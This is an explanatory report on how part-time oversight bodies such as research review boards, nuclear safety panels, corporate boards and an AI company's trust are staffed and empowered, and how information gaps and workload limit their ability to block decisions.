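# Part-Time Overseers of Fast-Moving Technical Organizations: Staffing, Access to Information and the Power to Block

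## What part-time overseers are and what powers they hold

A part-time overseer is a body that checks an organization's decisions and whose members, paid or unpaid, have other main jobs. Research hospitals, nuclear operators, drug companies and AI developers all have such bodies. These organizations' work can hurt people who have no say in it, and a deadline or budget often gives management, the full-time executives and staff who run the organization, a reason to go ahead.

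The meetings are similar across fields. A few outside members receive a file some days beforehand. The people seeking approval write the file, choosing which test results to include and how much space to give each risk, and they usually attend the meeting to answer questions. The members read what they can, discuss it, vote or give an opinion, and return to their own jobs until the next meeting, which may be months away.

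### Who sits on these bodies

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded research on human subjects before it starts and review the riskier studies at least once a year while they run. *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, traces the system to abuses such as the injection of cancer cells into chronically ill patients at a New York hospital. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The institution usually appoints the members, mostly from its own staff. The country has about 2,300 boards, most of them at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of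 Congress. Independent boards, which belong to no research institution, review a growing share of drug research.

A hospital ethics committee considers disputed questions about a patient's care, such as whether to continue life support when the family and the doctors disagree. The hospital appoints the members, who are typically doctors, nurses, social workers and chaplains, and sometimes include a lawyer or a local resident.

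A nuclear safety review board is a panel of senior experts that a plant's operator periodically brings in to judge how safely the plant runs. Holtec International lists a former chief executive of the Canadian operator Bruce Power, a former vice president of the Three Mile Island plant and a retired chief nuclear officer as members of the board for the Palisades plant in Michigan. They review equipment failures, proposed design changes and the plant's record of fixing known problems, and they report to senior executives. Operators normally choose the members of these panels, but state officials pick the members of an independent committee at California's Diablo Canyon plant.

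A data monitoring committee follows a clinical trial while it runs. The sponsor appoints a few outside physicians and statisticians, who see the accumulating results for each group of patients, while the investigators and the sponsor usually do not. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment does harm or works so well that withholding it from the comparison group is hard to defend.

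A company's board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive, and in an ordinary company the stockholders elect the board. Many directors have other jobs. Boards assign particular subjects to committees of a few directors. Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* that the safety and risk committee at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

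Anthropic also has a trust with power over its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who elect and remove some of its directors. They also advise on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks, but Anthropic does not expect them to get involved in its daily business. According to Anthropic, sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) that the trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health organization, the head of a foreign-policy think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard astrophysicist, with one seat vacant.

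### Four grades of power

An overseer may have the power to advise, to delay a decision, to withhold an approval that the decision needs, or to remove managers.

Overseers who can only advise leave the decision with whoever already held it. Most hospital ethics committees and nuclear safety review boards are limited to advice, and formally so are data monitoring committees. Holtec lists its board's duties as examining, evaluating and assessing, and the executives who hear the board's views decide what to do. Advice can still put pressure on the people who receive it. A sponsor that continues a trial after its own committee has recommended stopping will have a lot to explain to regulators, and perhaps to a court, if a patient then dies. That pressure depends on other people learning of the advice, so it is much weaker when only executives see a committee's opinions.

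A legal requirement to have an advisory body guarantees outside experts a hearing, which has some value, but does not give them a veto. Some US reactor licences, for example, have required an off-site review committee, similar in kind to the one at Palisades, but that requirement does not let the committee stop the plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee*, a trade association bulletin, sets out a plan to remove the formal requirement and then scale the committees to what the industry's own performance standards call for.

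An overseer with the power to delay can hold a decision for a set time or until they get an answer. OpenAI has given its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its directors, this power over model releases. Delay is most useful when the members can use the time, say to commission another test, and when management has something to lose by waiting. A two-month hold puts far more pressure on a company launching a product in a fast market than on one constructing a building over ten years. A delay with no end date amounts to a veto, at least until someone with higher authority lifts it.

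IRBs have the clearest power to withhold a required approval. A board can approve a study, require changes first, or reject it. University officials can reject research that the board has approved, but they cannot approve research that it has not. Most of the board, including at least one nonscientist, must attend the meeting, and a majority of those present must vote for the study. The smallest lawful board has five members, so three make a quorum, and two of those three can stop a study. The board can later suspend or end its approval if the researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

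This veto has limits. One experienced reviewer may approve certain low-risk research on the board's behalf but may not refuse it. A refusal requires a full meeting, written reasons and a chance for the investigator to reply, so it can take much more work than an approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, boards should also not count the possible long-range effects of applying the new knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among the risks they weigh. The head of a federal department can waive the requirements for particular studies, as long as the waiver is consistent with the ethical principles behind the rules.

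In a few places, hospital ethics committees can make binding decisions, for instance when doctors want to stop a treatment that the family wants to continue.

The power to remove managers is the strongest of the four, but it doesn't by itself stop the release of a particular model. A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive. Anthropic's trust has a less direct influence because it chooses directors. It fills four of the seven board seats, while common stockholders fill two and preferred investors one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by loops on the forum LessWrong. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. The power to remove managers works mostly in advance, by influencing what executives expect their directors to tolerate.

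It is less clear whether the trust can also block a decision directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block major decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic's own description of the trust mentions a weaker power, the right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business.

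A body can hold a higher one of the four grades of power and lack a lower one. A trust that can replace most of a board, for example, may have no way to delay a single product. An IRB can halt a study but has no power over the dean who championed it. An overseer's power also depends heavily on the default, meaning what happens if the overseer does nothing.

| Body | Usual power | If the body does nothing |
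|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | Withholds a required approval; can suspend it later | New research waits |
| Hospital ethics committee | Advises; decides in a few places | Doctors, patient and family settle the matter |
| Nuclear safety review board | Advises | The plant keeps running |
| Data monitoring committee | Advises, including on whether to stop | The trial continues |
| Company board committee | Varies with its charter, from advice to the full board to a power to delay or approve | Management usually goes ahead |
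| Anthropic's trust | Elects and removes directors; advises | The sitting directors carry on |

An IRB that cannot muster a quorum holds research up. A nuclear board that skips a meeting changes nothing at the plant.

### Information asymmetry and speed

Information asymmetry is the gap between what management knows about a decision and what the overseer knows. Suppose an engineering team ran thirty tests and put ten in the file. An overseer could study those ten carefully and still not learn that the other twenty exist. This can happen without anyone lying, because a file short enough for busy people to read has to leave most things out, and the people who choose what to omit tend to believe in the project. Even if the overseer saw all thirty tests, they might not have the training to tell which one matters. An oversight body can therefore have formal authority, the right on paper to decide,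 while whoever holds the facts keeps real authority, effective control over the outcome.

In American medical research in the 1990s, institutional review boards had a veto. But one chair told the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General that a lack of resources forced boards to rely on investigators to report promptly and accurately on their own studies. Data monitoring committees had the trial results but could only make recommendations. The inspectors found little communication between the committees and the boards.

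Speed widens the gap, partly because news has to wait for the next meeting. If a committee meets every three months, news that breaks at a random time waits six weeks on average and three months at worst. The file will usually be current if plans change twice a year, but a team that revises its product every week makes about thirteen revisions between meetings, and the members may discuss a version that no longer exists.

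US research rules require investigators to run a study as the review board approved it and to submit any proposed change to the board before making it, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to subjects. The protocol therefore stays stable even when the science around it moves quickly. An outside body that oversees a software developer seldom has anything so stable to review.

Specialist knowledge also goes out of date. Federal officials designed the IRB system in the 1970s for studies that typically had one investigator, one teaching hospital and a small group of subjects. By 1998 boards were reviewing research on gene testing and gene therapy, and the Office of Inspector General found that many lacked the scientific expertise to assess it. An untrained reader might not notice some of the ethical problems. Boards could hire consultants, but that cost money and slowed the reviews further.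 Keeping up with a fast-moving field is close to a full-time job, and part-time members already have other jobs. Anthropic's trustees have experience in global health, foreign policy, central banking and astrophysics, which an AI company may well need, but they have to depend on people closer to the work for the details of its newest models.

Time pressure also makes it harder for members to ask questions, because a member who asks for one more analysis holds everyone up. The same inspectors described research sponsors who wanted rapid product development, pressed for quick reviews and shopped around for boards that would treat them as customers.

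### What overseers need in order to use their powers

How much of the gap an overseer can close depends on its resources. Members need time to read and ask questions as well as to meet. Staff who work for the overseer and answer to it can follow the work between meetings. Federal rules require research institutions to give their IRBs sufficient staff but don't specify how many. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, does give a number, but for a different arrangement. Its review plan calls for at least five full-time engineers on site who report to a corporate official elsewhere, in addition to the usual independent review. Those engineers can follow the plant far more closely than a visiting panel can, but they are still the company's employees. An overseer also needs money to pay for staff and outside tests, and if management sets the overseer's budget, management can cut it.

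An access right is an enforceable right to see documents, data, sites or employees without management's permission. In the Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2025), senior executives from the British nuclear industry recommend that in-house oversight teams have authority to "go anywhere, look at anything" and a way to raise concerns outside their chain of command. Access is of little use without notice of decisions, because overseers won't know to request documents about a plan they haven't heard of.

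What happens when management defies an overseer depends on whether the law backs the overseer's powers. A university that lets a federally funded study start without its IRB's approval breaks a federal rule and puts the funding at risk. The British guide is voluntary, so an operator that keeps its oversight team out of a building does not break the law just by departing from the guide.

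## Why control of information can cancel a veto

A binding veto lets an overseer stop a proposal, but the overseer still has to work out which proposals to stop. An overseer who can't tell dangerous proposals from sound ones has to treat them alike, and if most are sound, the sensible policy is to approve them all.

### A veto over a hundred launches

Suppose a company brings 100 product launches to its overseer over several years, and ten of them are unsafe. Counting the effects on everyone, a safe launch is worth 1 and an unsafe launch is worth −5. The overseer can block any launch but doesn't know which ten are unsafe. Approving all 100 gains 90 from the safe launches and loses 50 from the unsafe ones, for a total of 40. Blocking all of them gives a total of 0. Blocking some at random is also worse than approving all of them, because each blocked launch lowers the expected total by 0.4.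 A conscientious overseer therefore approves all 100, and the veto adds nothing because the same launches would have gone ahead without an overseer.

Now the overseer gets a check that management doesn't control. It catches 60% of unsafe launches and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, so on average it flags 6 of the 10 unsafe launches and 4.5 of the 90 safe ones, and the overseer blocks them all. The remaining 85.5 safe launches add 85.5 and the 4 remaining unsafe ones subtract 20, for a total of 65.5. That is 25.5 more than without the check, so 25.5 is the most that would be worth paying for it. With perfect knowledge, the total would be 90.

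A check has to be fairly accurate before it should change any decision. The overseer should block a launch only when the chance that it is unsafe is above one in six, the point at which the expected loss from approving it equals the expected gain. Of the launches flagged above, 57% are unsafe, which is well above that threshold, so the overseer should block them. A cruder check might catch the same 60% of unsafe launches but also flag 40% of the safe ones. It would flag 6 unsafe launches and 36 safe ones. Only one in seven flagged launches would then be unsafe, which is below the threshold, so the overseer should ignore the flags and approve everything again.

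If management runs the check and wants every launch to go ahead, it can withhold all the flags, and the total returns to 40. Withholding half of them at random halves the gain. Management could even leave the overseer worse off than with no check by passing on only the false alarms, perhaps on products it cares little about. An overseer who trusted those flags would block 4.5 good launches and no bad ones.

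| What reaches the overseer | Safe launches approved | Unsafe launches approved | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 10 | 90 − 50 = 40 |
| Every flag from the check | 85.5 | 4 | 85.5 − 20 = 65.5 |
| Half the flags, at random | 87.75 | 7 | 87.75 − 35 = 52.75 |
| Only the false alarms | 85.5 | 10 | 85.5 − 50 = 35.5 |
| The truth about every launch | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Management can get much the same result without hiding anything, by choosing easy tests or setting a high threshold for what counts as a flag. Suspicion alone doesn't help the overseer, because an overseer who discards the check is no better informed than before, and approval is still the better choice.

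### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a general model of this problem. One party has the right to decide and another finds and carries out projects, such as a board of directors and its management. In this report, the overseer is the first party and management is the second.

1. Several possible projects look identical until someone investigates them. At least one would be very bad for each side, so neither side wants to choose blindly. Doing nothing is worth zero.
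2. Each side decides how much effort to spend on learning. The overseer learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and management does so with probability *e*. A side that fails learns nothing.
3. Management, if it has learned the facts, recommends the project it likes best.
4. The overseer decides. An informed overseer picks their own favorite, worth *B* to them. An uninformed overseer accepts the recommendation, which is worth *αB* to them on average. The number *α* is above zero and at most one, and it measures how far the two sides' interests agree.

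The overseer's expected gain, before accounting for their own effort, is therefore *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. Suppose the overseer learns the facts, and so makes the real choice, in 20% of cases, while management learns them 90% of the time. Management's recommendation then prevails in 72% of cases, and in the other 8% nobody knows enough to propose anything. Management therefore has real authority over most decisions, even though the overseer has formal authority over all of them.

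The overseer's ignorance is partly a choice. An overseer that learns the facts can replace management's preferred option with its own, for a gain of (1 − *αe*)*B*. If *α* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.9, the gain is only 28% of *B*, and a busy person may reasonably decide that the reading isn't worth the time. Managers put more work into learning when they expect their choice to stand. An overseer that trusts well-informed managers therefore studies less, which encourages the managers to learn more and widens the gap in knowledge between them.

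Aghion and Tirole show that several ordinary pressures can leave an overseer less informed. Someone who supervises many activities learns less about each. Urgency also discourages investigation, because every week of it delays the product's profits, and for a short-lived product the best plan is a cursory look. They point out that company directors, or outside members of a thesis jury, who get involved only when the document arrives usually have to approve it. When several owners split the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate, although with enough owners the group may still end up better informed.

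The model does not fit a safety overseer exactly. Its decision-maker can substitute a different project, while most overseers with a veto can only refuse. Aghion and Tirole also count the subordinate's initiative as a benefit that close supervision would stifle, so a company can gain by keeping its bosses overloaded. People whom an unsafe product might injure have less reason to value that initiative. Aghion and Tirole accept that closer monitoring simply improves behavior when everyone knows in advance which action is wrong, as with embezzlement.

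Their conclusion that an uninformed decision-maker loses all control also assumes that the decision-maker would rather have management's favorite project than none. In a footnote they describe an exception. If one of the plausible projects would do real harm, and management can prove which one it is, the decision-maker can withhold approval until management rules that project out. An overseer who knows nothing could then use a veto to obtain information. Whether this works depends on what management can prove and what it has reason to disclose.

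### Advice that nobody can check

The simplest case is a bare assurance, such as a manager's statement that a risk is low. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that a better-informed speaker whose preferred outcome differs somewhat from the listener's will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected part of the proof and confirmed the theorem.

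An example shows why an overseer can't rely on exact reports. Suppose a product's risk is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The overseer wants to require safeguards that match the risk, and management wants them 10 points weaker. If the overseer took reports at face value, a manager facing a risk of 60 would report 50. The overseer would learn to add 10, and the manager would respond by lowering the figure further, until the reports became meaningless.

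A coarse report can still be credible. Suppose management says only whether the risk is above or below 70. The overseer then sets safeguards at the middle of the reported range, which is 85 for "above" and 35 for "below". A manager facing a risk of exactly 70 would like safeguards at 60, and is indifferent between the two levels because each is 25 points away. At any higher risk the manager prefers the stricter level, and at any lower risk the looser one, so management has an interest in reporting honestly. But the overseer cannot get a more precise report than this, and so cannot tell a risk of 5 from a risk of 65.

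The number of ranges falls as the two sides disagree more. In this example, a difference of 2 points allows five ranges, while a difference of 25 points or more leaves no believable message. Yes-or-no decisions can be even harder, because a manager who wants every product launched will call every product safe, so the word carries no information.

### When silence gives bad news away

The overseer's position looks better if management can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this research to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published on it in 1981. Suppose products have verifiable safety scores from 1 to 10. A manager whose product scored 10 will disclose the score, since silence would group the product with worse ones. The undisclosed scores are then 9 at best, so a manager with a 9 discloses too, then a manager with an 8, and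 so on. In the end, only the manager of the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the overseer can treat silence as a sign of the lowest score.

The argument holds only if the overseer knows that management has the evidence. If managers may not have run a test, they can stay quiet about it without admitting anything. The overseer must also notice that evidence is missing, which is hard when a file looks complete without it. Finally, someone on the overseer's side must be able to verify the evidence, or the overseer is still relying on management's word.

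Even with all of this in place, the overseer has to be willing to block a launch when management offers no proof of safety. In the example of the hundred launches, if the overseer habitually approves launches without proof, managers with safe products gain nothing by providing it, so a lack of proof doesn't distinguish unsafe launches from safe ones. The overseer could instead announce that nothing will launch without proof of safety. Suppose management can prove that 60 of the 90 safe launches are safe. Those 60 go ahead, for a total gain of 60. The other 40, of which 30 are safe and 10 unsafe, would together lose 20, so the overseer has good reason to stick to the rule.

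If management can prove only 30 launches safe, the overseer's threat to refuse the rest is not believable. The 70 unproven launches include 60 safe ones and are worth 10 overall, so an overseer who cares about the total would approve them. Management can see this and wait. In this example, the threat is believable only if management can prove more than 40 launches safe. A veto can therefore force management to share information in a field with good tests, but is much less able to do so in a new field where nobody yet knows how to show that a product is safe.

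### Why a tough monitor may hear less

A stricter overseer can make managers more guarded. Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the boss's is better off keeping the boss uninformed, because an informed boss will overrule more often. When their interests largely align, the subordinate may gain by sharing information, since the boss can then find a good project the subordinate missed.

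*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; final version published 2007) applied this to company directors who both advise and monitor the chief executive. In the model, only the chief executive may know which set of projects is worth investigating, and the directors have time to investigate just one. If the chief executive tells them which, they can give useful advice, but they can also take over the decision more effectively, and the chief executive values control.

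In the model, the board has an independence score between 0 and 1, and a more independent board finds it easier to confront the chief executive. Telling the board the facts brings the chief executive better advice, whose value does not depend on the board's independence. It also raises the chance that the board will take over, by an amount proportional to its independence. If the chief executive cares enough about control, there may be a level of independence above which the risk of losing it outweighs the value of the advice. The chief executive shares everything up to that level and nothing above it, so a small increase in independence can cut off the board's information completely.

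Shareholders in the model sometimes do best with a board just friendly enough that the chief executive keeps sharing information with it. Adams and Ferreira also consider splitting the work, as some European companies do, between one board that advises and another that supervises. The chief executive can speak freely to the advisers only if they don't pass the information to the supervisors. The supervisors may therefore learn little, and Adams and Ferreira quote a description of the information flow to German supervisory boards as "sparse".

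The model probably applies best to bodies that managers or professionals consult by choice. For example, a doctor who can decide whether to bring a case to a hospital ethics committee may be less inclined to do so if the committee can overrule them. The effect should be weaker when management doesn't want the overseer's advice, because it then has little reason to share information even with a friendly overseer. It should also be weaker where the overseer can obtain records directly, since the result depends on the chief executive's control over what the board learns. Adams and Ferreira conclude that more independence will not improve governance unless directors also get better access to information, but they do not recommend weak boards in every case. They also admit that it would be hard to measure how much managers tell their boards, so the central mechanism remains largely untested.

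### Evidence from company boards

Researchers have tested the related prediction that outside directors help less at companies that outsiders find hard to understand. Simply comparing companies could mislead, because a company in trouble may add outside directors in response. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn that many studies fail to separate the effects that a board's membership and its actions have on each other.

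*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoided much of this problem by using changes in the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules required audit committees made up entirely of independent directors, and the exchanges also required independent majorities on whole boards. The study compared how performance changed between 2000 and 2005 at companies that already complied in 2000 and at companies that had to add outsiders.

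The researchers used stock analysts' work to estimate how hard each company was to understand. A company scored as harder if few analysts followed it, if their earnings forecasts disagreed, or if the forecasts turned out to be wrong. The researchers combined these three measures into one index.

*The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) reports that adding independent directors had no clear effect on average, but that results differed when companies were split by information cost. In the quarter of companies that were easiest to understand, a 10% increase in the share of independent directors went with a 1.3% higher return on assets and a 3.8% higher annual stock return. Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, was 8.1% higher. In the hardest quarter, the same increase went with a 1.7% lower return on assets, a 2.4% lower annual stock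 return and a 15.8% lower Tobin's Q.

This is good evidence that independence can help or hurt depending on what outsiders can learn, but weaker evidence about why. Tung notes that directors see far more than analysts do, so a company that puzzles analysts may be clear enough to its own board. Managers also influence analysts' forecasts through the guidance they give. How hard information is to get can also change in response to the board. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* examined a rule change that forced some companies to make their boards more independent, and found that information asymmetry at those companies then changed. It concluded that companies can adjust how open they are to suit their boards. This fits poorly with the idea that a tougher board must accept being told less.

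These results are more limited as evidence about safety bodies. Return on assets and stock prices measure what happens to the owners' money. An overseer who stops a profitable but dangerous product may lower both, even if the decision is right for everyone else. A company can also earn high returns for years before a rare accident, so five years of accounts would seldom show whether a board had made one less likely. The index also measures how predictable a company's earnings are, which has little to do with whether an outsider could judge a reactor's valves or an AI model's behavior.

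The reforms changed who sat on the boards but did not separately give some directors more staff or better access to information, so the results cannot show how much those remedies would help. A company board can also dismiss the chief executive, a power that an IRB or a data monitoring committee lacks. For such bodies, the study supports the fairly modest lesson that members' independence does not make up for a lack of information.

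### Four qualities in one person

In *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring*, Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) offer an explanation for why the share of independent directors predicts so little. They argue that a director is likely to monitor well only with all four of these qualities: independence, expertise in the subject at hand, enough time and attention ("bandwidth"), and the motivation to use them. Expertise has to match the subject, so a skilled accountant may still be a poor monitor of environmental compliance.

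Each quality is less common than a board's published membership suggests. Tung describes a study in which Hwang and Kim checked whether directors on Fortune 100 boards between 1996 and 2005 shared a background with the chief executive, such as a university, military service or home region. Boards that were independent only in the usual legal sense paid chief executives about as much as other boards. Boards where most directors were legally independent and also had few such ties paid $3.3 million less on average, in a sample where average pay was $12.8 million. The study did not account for some other known social influences on pay, so shared background may not explain the whole difference.

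Even a willing director can lack time. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, found weaker profits at companies where most outside directors held three or more board seats. Directors also need enough motivation to withstand some unpleasantness. Hambrick and colleagues cite research by Westphal and Khanna in which directors who had taken part in moves against one chief executive, such as a dismissal, tended to be ostracized by fellow directors on their other boards.

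Hambrick and colleagues insist that the same director must have all four qualities. If half of all directors had each quality, independently of the others, only one in sixteen would have all four. A board of ten would then have a slightly less than even chance of including such a director, though its averages could still look respectable. The researchers expect having one such director to predict a board's success better than the usual measures do, and two or more to be better still, because those directors can back each other up.

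This theory's authors left it for others to test. Duchin and colleagues found that directors' financial or academic expertise had no significant effect on company performance, which may count against the theory. But testing expertise alone doesn't show what happens when it is combined with the other three qualities.

If the theory holds beyond companies, membership rules that require different qualities from different people have a weakness. An IRB can satisfy the federal rule with a scientist who works for the university and an outsider with no scientific training. The scientist may see a flaw in a colleague's study but be reluctant to object, while the outsider would be willing to object but doesn't see the flaw.

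## How much members must review and how little time they have

Members who are independent, expert and motivated still need time to read a file and discuss it. In the late 1990s, inspectors from the HHS Office of Inspector General visited six academic health centers and looked at their review boards' most recent meetings. The meetings typically lasted about two and a half hours. On average, members dealt with 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 changes to approved studies and 21 reports of adverse events, such as an unexpected illness in a research subject. That left about 1.6 minutes for each of the 91 items.

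Seachrist, a journalist who covered a draft of the inspectors' report, attributed these figures to a single meeting of one board. The final report gives them as an average, which is more troubling because it suggests that this load was normal at these centers.

The boards probably didn't divide their time evenly. Members may only have noted the nine expedited reviews, since a single reviewer can handle those outside the meeting, and they could have passed routine changes in a batch. But even if they had spent the whole meeting on the 18 new studies, each would have had just over eight minutes.

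### Caseloads at research review boards

In 1974 and 1975, the average review board considered 43 proposals a year. By 1998, some of the boards that inspectors visited were reviewing more than 2,000 studies. New studies at these centers had increased by an average of 42% in five years. Large trials with many sites also generated many adverse-event reports. One board had received several boxes of them within a few weeks, and another was getting about 200 a month.

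Many boards had to do this work with the same staff and budget as before. Their members also had less time to volunteer, because hospitals under pressure to cut costs wanted doctors to bring in more income. Many boards coped by asking one or two members to read each study and summarize it for the rest. At some, the full board discussed a study little or not at all unless an assigned reader raised a concern. Boards often had to leave checks on research already under way to the last few minutes of a meeting.

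The inspectors gathered information from about 75 boards, sat in on meetings and accompanied drug regulators on inspections, but they did not audit any board or measure the system's results. The six centers they visited were among the most heavily funded in the country, so their boards were busier than most. The inspectors stated that they had not documented widespread harm to research subjects. Two professional associations complained that some of the wording was alarmist and went further than the methods justified.

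A survey for the National Institutes of Health, published the same month, was much more favorable. *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491* (Bell, Whiton and Connelly, 1998) studied 491 boards and questioned more than 2,000 researchers, board members and officials. It concluded that the system gave adequate protection at a reasonable cost. Nearly all chairs and members agreed that their own board protected research subjects, as did 83% of researchers. Their opinions are weak evidence of safety because they ran the system or needed its approval. The changes researchers made to their plans are more informative. Among those whose studies went to a full board, 49% changed their plans, compared with 24% of those who had an expedited review. Even hurried boards were having some effect, although the consent form problem that chairs reported most often was unclear language.

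The survey's figures support the inspectors' account of rushed reviews. In the 10 percent of boards with the fewest cases, a new study that went to the full board got 21 minutes of meeting time. In the busiest 10 percent, it got about three minutes.

Members' hours outside meetings made up for some of this. The busiest tenth of boards, about 49, each carried out roughly 2,140 reviews in a year, counting new studies, annual checks and changes. Such a board had about 20 members, who each gave 108 hours a year, for a total of about 2,100 hours, or one hour of one member's time per review. If everyone attended, full meetings took up 50 of each member's 108 hours, which left about half an hour per review for one member to read the file. Some reviews needed little time, so the harder ones could get more.

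Comparable figures since then are scarce. Catania, Lo and colleagues (2008) examined workload and membership again a decade later in *Survey of U.S. Human Research Protection Organizations*. A trade-press survey, *IRB protocols workloads rise in 2012*, found that 69% of respondents had seen no change in staff and 27% had lost staff. Nesom, Petrof and Moore surveyed 55 board directors for *Operational Characteristics of Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) in the United States* and noted that there was little systematic research on how boards operate. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covered 198 papers on research ethics review around the world, of which 147 assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants. It is therefore hard to say how much review time a board needs to protect participants.

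Some large research centers improved the staffing of their review boards only after the government stepped in. Federal regulators suspended research at Johns Hopkins University in 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study. A person interviewed for Relias Media's *IRBs say there’s too much work, not enough help* named Johns Hopkins, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania among the best-staffed institutions, and said regulators had forced them to improve.

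A light caseload can cause problems too. *Final Report on Low-Volume Institutional Review Boards* (Brown, 1998) describes a follow-up by the inspector general's office at 12 hospital boards that reviewed a median of 44 new studies a year. Their caseloads had barely grown, but many had less than one full-time employee for all their administrative work. Some experts thought that members who saw very few studies never learned to judge how risky one was compared with another. A consultant had watched one such board review a gene therapy study without raising ethical issues that she considered controversial. The sample was small and the inspectors found the boards through earlier contacts, so the report shows only that members need practice as well as time.

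### Company boards

Company directors make fewer decisions than a busy review board, but on a wider range of subjects. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) compares directors' duties with the time they have, using company filings, surveys by advisory firms and interviews with eight directors and board advisers. In 2024, the boards of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had 10.8 members on average and met 7.7 times. A decade earlier, they were the same size and met 8.1 times.

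Their duties grew a great deal in the meantime. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had already given them a more active role in checking financial reports. Later rules required bank directors to oversee the bank's capital, its data security and its controls on money laundering. Since 2019, judges in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, have also looked closely at how boards spend their time. In a case against Boeing's directors, the court criticized the board for spending more time on public relations than on safety after the first crash of a 737 MAX. Law firms then advised their clients to set up new committees and add subjects to their boards' agendas.

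Judging by the number of meetings, committees have not taken up much of the extra work. At the 24 largest companies in the index, boards and their committees held about 38 meetings a year in 2015 and about 35 in 2023. When Lockheed Martin gave its governance committee responsibility for environmental and social issues, the committee continued to meet four times a year. These figures don't show whether meetings got longer, and they leave out informal calls, which several interviewees said had become more common. Shapira and colleagues doubt that calls help much, because boards don't make decisions or keep minutes on them.

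Shapira and colleagues cite an advisory firm's estimate that a director of a large company gets about 600 pages before a meeting and spends three to four hours on them, or about 20 seconds a page. At two minutes a page, the same file would take 20 hours. In the firm's 2024 survey, 57% of directors had trouble finding the key messages in their papers, up from 50% a year earlier, and 42% felt that managers were not open enough about bad news. Advisory firms have an interest in finding such problems because they sell help with them, but even if directors read for twice as long as estimated, they would still be skimming.

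Tired readers take shortcuts. They may accept management's explanation without looking for another, or defer to the one colleague who seems to know the subject. Directors who have worked hard on cybersecurity may feel they have done their share and pay less attention to everything else.

Even directors who have read every page must choose what to discuss. One interviewee described having ten issues, picking the top three, and either dropping the rest or raising them on the sidelines of the meeting. Shapira and colleagues think boards often choose badly because they favor subjects that a court or regulator might later ask about. This could help get attention for an established safety concern that the law already covers, but boards may never discuss a new danger that no rule covers.

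The study shows that duties grew while the number of meetings did not, but it does not show how many bad decisions resulted. The researchers found their eight interviewees through referrals and used the interviews mainly as background. Fich and Shivdasani found weaker profits at companies with busy directors, which is consistent with overload. But busy directors may also be more likely to join certain kinds of company, so the comparison does not prove that lack of time caused the weaker profits.

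### When the number of decisions doubles

Board members can read different files at the same time, but they must all take part in the same discussions. Suppose a board has *N* members who each give *H* hours a year, including *M* hours in meetings. It faces *D* decisions a year and assigns *k* members to read the file for each one. Each reader then has *N*(*H* − *M*) / (*kD*) hours per file, and the board has *M* / *D* hours to discuss each decision.

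A hypothetical board, much like the busiest ones in the 1998 survey, has 20 members who each give 110 hours a year, 50 of them in meetings. Each year, 300 decisions need proper attention, and two members read each file. That gives each reader two hours per file and the board ten minutes to discuss each decision, which the example assumes is just enough.

Now suppose the organization speeds up and brings 600 decisions a year. If nothing else changes, each reader has one hour per decision and each discussion lasts five minutes. The table shows the effects of several remedies, with each member giving the same 110 hours in every row.

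| Arrangement for 600 decisions a year | Time for each of two readers | Discussion per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Twice as many meeting hours | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Twice as many members on one board | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Two panels of 10 members each | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Two boards of 20 members each | 2 hours | 10 minutes |

Only the last arrangement restores both the reading and the discussion, but it needs twice as many people. Part-time members can't easily keep up with an organization that doubles its output every year or two.

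### More meetings and more members

Extra meetings help only if members work more hours in total, since otherwise the meetings take time from reading. In the example, each member would need 220 hours a year instead of 110 to keep up with 600 decisions. Shapira and colleagues give several reasons why companies avoid adding meetings. Outside directors are busy and their calendars are hard to match, and nearly all S&P 500 companies now pay them a fixed fee, so an extra meeting earns them nothing. People also lose concentration in long sessions, and directors who met every two weeks might start running the company instead of overseeing it.

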